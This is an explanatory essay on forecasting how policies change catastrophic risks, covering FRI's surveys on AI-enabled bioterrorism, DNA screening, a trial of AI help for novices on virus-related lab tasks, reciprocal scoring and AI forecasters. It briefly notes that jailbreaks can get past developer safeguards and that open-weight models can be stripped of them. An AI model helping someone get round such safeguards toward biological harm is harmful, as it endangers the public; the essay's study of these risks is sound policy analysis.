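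Respondents also had almost no past cases to learn from. No one has yet caused an epidemic deliberately, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites figures showing that biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. In their later survey, Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases from laboratories as human-caused. If respondents to the first study read "human-caused" the same way, their baseline includes the risk of accidents, which protection against jailbreaks would barely affect.

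The safeguards might work less well than respondents expected. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that jailbreaks can get past defences that developers use in isolation, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current DNA screening as uneven. FRI asked about safeguards that companies and governments have put in place, so careful respondents should already have allowed for some failures, but others may have assumed that the safeguards work. If all respondents assumed this, and the whole package has a 30% chance of failing, the expected risk is 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.25%, or about 0.66%, and the safeguards would remove 63% of the added risk instead of 89%.

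Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty, since the forecast assumes that governments have dealt with them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that anyone can adapt such models in private, beyond the reach of regulators. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* adds that some developers will probably publish models with no safeguards. A government can forbid future releases, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. If an open model gains the capability before such a rule takes effect, governments can no longer fully meet the condition in FRI's question.

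DNA screening is the part of the package that would still work, because an attacker needs materials no matter which AI model gave the advice. It was not yet a general legal requirement in the United States in mid-2026. In 2009, synthesis companies formed a consortium to run voluntary safeguards, according to the open letter *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, hosted by the Foundation for American Innovation. The letter's signatories called on legislators to make screening mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates the letter to 3 June 2026 and lists life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories.

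### Righetti's estimate of attacks by individuals

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the FRI study, also made his own estimate for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. This addresses part of the objection about tests, because he sets out each step between a capability and its consequences. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people, and counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people.

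His model estimates risk by multiplying the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. Multiplying that risk by the number of deaths per epidemic gives the expected harm. In his AI scenario, AI models enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and also help with planning.

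| Annual risk of an epidemic | Before | In the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) |
| Median of his 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |

The brackets show 90% ranges. Righetti assumes no new safeguards, so his 1.0% corresponds to FRI's forecasts with the capability and without safeguards. FRI's nearest figure is the 1.25% for a model that helps 50% of non-experts. His lower death threshold makes little difference, because he thinks about 95% of these epidemics would kill more than 100,000 people. His estimates are lower than FRI's, as expected, since they leave out states and larger groups.

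The match is weaker support than it looks. Righetti used the FRI survey to help estimate how many people could succeed in the laboratory. FRI recommended his five superforecaster reviewers because they had given good answers in that survey. All 11 reviewers also read a draft of his reasoning before making their own estimates, which he acknowledges could have anchored them.

The model is more useful for finding out what the result depends on. In the AI scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the additional people are less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti also assumes that graduates become twice as likely to try once they know AI could help them. He has little evidence for that figure and calls willingness to attack one of the weakest parts of the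 model.

The same steps could help someone examine FRI's forecast for safeguards. Closed weights and protection against jailbreaks would mainly reduce the share of people able to make a virus, while DNA screening would increase the share who get stopped. For the risk to fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, the safeguards together would have to prevent about two in three of the epidemics that would otherwise occur. Specialists in DNA screening and AI security can judge that fraction more easily than a probability of 0.4%.

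## Checking the forecasts

Governments either set up a crisis communications network or they don't, so nobody will ever observe what happens both with and without it. If they set it up, researchers can eventually compare the forecast that assumed it with what happened, but they will have no outcome for the forecast without it. They can score the baseline forecast either way, but that score won't show whether the network made a difference.

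Researchers will learn little even from the forecasts they can score when the outcome is rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5% and expects no benefit from the network, while another expects the network to lower the risk to 3.75%. If the network exists and no catastrophe occurs, the forecasters will have given that outcome probabilities of 95% and 96.25%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.013. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 3.75% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to observe about 4,200 separate histories with the network and 4,200 without it.

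The remaining checks are indirect. Researchers can test how well respondents predict one another's forecasts, or how well they predict related events in the near future.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The organisers don't need to know the true answer, so they can score questions about the effects of policies. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that a forecaster's best strategy is usually to work out the right answer, because she expects capable people in the other group to do the same.

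They illustrate this with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these shared answers would be stable, because a forecaster who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But suppose everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Then the other two can win only by doing the modelling as well.

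Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Let θ be the true value, f a person's forecast and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts. The person loses α(f − θ)² for being wrong, because she cares about the truth, and π(f − f̄)² for differing from the others, because of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say:

f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π)

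If everyone's information is unbiased, the two expectations are equal and she reports her honest estimate. A larger prize also gives her a reason to gather better information.

The same formula shows how the method can fail. If a forecaster believes a risk is 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and gives winning the prize four times as much weight as telling the truth, she will submit 4.2%. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. This answer is more convincing for elections than for nuclear catastrophes, because nobody has a record of forecasting those. Forecasters will also score well if they all make the same mistake.

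In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. The accuracy group could win $100 for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal group for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group only by random draw. On the main measure, the accuracy and reciprocal groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the lottery group.

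This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people on short-range questions with plenty of data. The evidence on policies is weaker. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 11 US policies and two policy bundles would change Covid-19 deaths. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the scoring rewards convergence, and nobody could observe the same pandemic with and without each policy.

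Williams and colleagues used the method differently in their nuclear study. Respondents gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe and for five crux questions. A respondent could therefore answer 1% for herself and 5% for the experts without contradiction. Her reciprocal score measured how well she knew expert opinion.

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the experts' median forecast of catastrophe, but experts were better at predicting their colleagues' medians on the crux questions. The third of experts who were least accurate at predicting the catastrophe median gave a median forecast of 25% themselves, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the most accurate third. The least accurate third may have assumed that their colleagues were as worried as they were. But experts who were better at predicting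 the crux medians tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. Giving more weight to high scorers could therefore raise or lower the risk estimate, depending on which score is used.

Neither score correlated significantly with views on how well the policies would work, so weighting the experts this way would probably not change the relative risks much. Williams and colleagues also caution that the link between reciprocal scores and real accuracy may not hold for distant events. None of their reciprocal questions was about policy effects, but a future survey could easily include some by having respondents predict the median relative risk for two or three policies.

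### A trial with both outcomes

A randomised trial avoids the central problem, because some participants receive the intervention and others don't. In August 2025 the nonprofit Active Site told FRI about a trial it was running on whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.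 The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Five people succeeded without AI (6.6%) and four with it (5.2%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Results on the individual tasks suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and an analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a typical improvement of about 1.4-fold, though it could not rule out no improvement.

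The table compares the result with the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues report. The last column divides one median by the other, so it only approximates what a typical respondent expected.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

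The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues warn that these differences are noisy, and none of their comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The overall error is clearer, because a 27% success rate in the AI group would have meant about 21 people finishing instead of four.

The ratio is the closest equivalent to a relative risk, and the virologists forecast it most accurately. They expected far too many novices to succeed, but they expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference. The trial shows that respondents overestimated the novices, but all three forecast ratios fall within its confidence interval, so it can't show that respondents misjudged how much AI multiplies success. Testing policy-conditional forecasts this way requires a trial large enough to measure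 the effect itself precisely.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

FRI also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, respondents' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a doubling. Respondents apparently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak. If the whole increase comes from AI's help in the laboratory, even a safeguard that removed that help completely would only bring the risk back to 0.3%, a cut of 57%.

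At a 50% success rate, the median forecast was 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% that FRI's earlier expert panel gave for a model that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The conditions differ, but the match suggests that such forecasts are fairly stable across panels, though both panels could be wrong in the same way.

After seeing the results, respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Active Site or another group could test those predictions within a few years. But near-term results may not settle much of the disagreement about a distant catastrophe. In an earlier FRI project, sceptics and worried participants debated the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the participants'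 forecasts implied that one of the best crux questions would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points when it resolved in 2030.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. A government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can offer only three kinds. She could point to similar past events, but there are none. She could use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but AI has no such theory. Or she could ask people to trust her judgment because she has been right before.

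They say a good record doesn't help much with rare events, and illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. With one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second. With the Brier score, which is also common, it would take around a trillion.

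They accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some settings, but say it solves neither the lack of similar events nor the problem with rare ones. The method also assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt is the case for AI extinction. And once a survey has published its medians, later respondents can score well by repeating them.

This argument applies only partly to FRI's policy surveys. Researchers know more about nuclear crises and past epidemics than about extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the lack of comparable events is a matter of degree. Some errors also cancel out when relative risk is calculated. Suppose a policy would cut a risk from 0.4% to 0.2%. A forecaster who overestimates both figures tenfold will answer 4% and 2%, and her relative risk of 0.5 will be correct. Her estimate of the absolute reduction will be ten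 times too large, which is one reason to trust the ranking of policies more than any estimate of lives saved.

But the forecaster who never goes below 1% would answer 1% both times. Her relative risk would be 1, so she would appear to think that a policy that halves the risk has no effect. People who add a fixed margin for unknown dangers to both forecasts will also understate the policy's proportional effect. A survey can reduce this problem by letting respondents enter very small probabilities, or by asking directly what fraction of the risk a policy would remove and checking that answer against the two forecasts.

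Williams and colleagues defend the use of numbers with an example of what happens without them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were favourable. This is a good reason to ask advisers for numerical estimates, but it doesn't meet the demand for justification. For that, a government would have to rely on the respondents' written reasoning.

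Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated the progress of AI itself every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. In the novice trial, however, most respondents overestimated what AI would do. Forecasters may underestimate what models can do on tests and overestimate how quickly those abilities help people in practice, but one trial is too little to establish a pattern.

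FRI's capability conditions limit the effect of mistakes about timing. In the earlier virology example, the respondent's baseline of 0.3% assumed a 10% chance that the capability would arrive in time. If the chance was really 50%, her baseline should have been 0.84%. Her forecast of 1.5% if the capability arrives would not change, so a government that has just learned the capability exists can still start from that figure.

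### Whether decision-makers can use the answers

Other critics have questioned whether forecasting research deserves the philanthropic funding it receives. FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't share most of the details because they were confidential. One critic objected that influence on a decision doesn't show that the decision got better. Rosenberg agreed and said that FRI had shared its evidence of impact mainly with its funders. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the forecasts improved any decision.

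Rosenberg said that policy-conditional forecasts were often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, but that fitting them to decision-makers' actual needs was one of the big remaining challenges. FRI's two policy surveys show why this is hard. A funder would find no estimate of deaths prevented in the first, and the headline figure from the second does not give legislators a separate estimate for a DNA screening law.

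Williams and colleagues recommend involving policymakers in choosing the questions and policies. This would help, but a survey that takes months may still finish after the decision. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster, which would let officials ask about the exact proposal they are considering.

### AI models as forecasters

FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, in September 2026. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, project page, 2026). FRI repeats the exercise every week.

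The launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), reports forecasts from four leading models. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Experts on an FRI panel who answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 0.3% and 2%.

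The models also forecast how the risk depends on AI progress. Each one predicts the highest score any model will reach on a general index of AI capability in six months, then assumes the score is at the 75th percentile of that prediction. Under that assumption, the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The condition is a level of capability rather than a policy, and the models can treat faster progress as a sign of other changes, so the figure does not estimate what slowing AI down would achieve. The accompanying white paper also applies the method to policy scenarios, in forecasts that FRI calls preliminary.

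Human experts' forecasts differed much more in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Their median forecast of a deadly global catastrophe related to AI by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. But in the rapid scenario, AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, a far bigger change than a somewhat higher score in six months. The two results therefore don't show that the models are less sensitive to AI progress than people are.

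An AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's main forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but most of that success may not carry over to policy questions. Alexander reported in November 2026 that, about a year earlier, FRI had tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The FRI staff he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They were working on a new benchmark to measure the gap.

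AI models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so four of them may make the same mistake. They can also find FRI's published medians when they search the web, which makes their agreement with human experts weaker evidence than it looks. FRI could test for this by blocking its reports from some of the searches.

To test causal forecasts, FRI is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like, so they can observe what happens with and without a policy. Suppose they replay a saved game 1,000 times with a treaty imposed on two rivals and 1,000 times with the treaty forbidden, and war breaks out in 180 and 200 of the games respectively. The treaty therefore cuts the risk of war from 20% to 18%. They then let the players decide whether to sign, and find that war breaks out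 in only 13% of the games where the rivals do, because friendly rivals sign more often. A good forecaster should answer 13% to the conditional question and 18% to the causal one. A forecaster who answers 13% to both has attributed some of the effect of the rivals' friendliness to the treaty.

The game can't show how accurate a model would be about real treaties. Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional and causal questions might be similar in the game and the real world, but nobody has tested this. The game would still help find models that confuse conditional questions with causal ones, and FRI could give human respondents the same test before a policy survey.

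*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI evaluators with access to developers' code and research notes forecast the chance of a biological disaster if a company deploys its model. A high forecast would trigger regulation. If the regulator blocked the release, nobody could find out whether the forecast was right. The regulator would see outcomes only for the models it allowed, so it could discover that it had been too lenient but rarely that it had been too strict.
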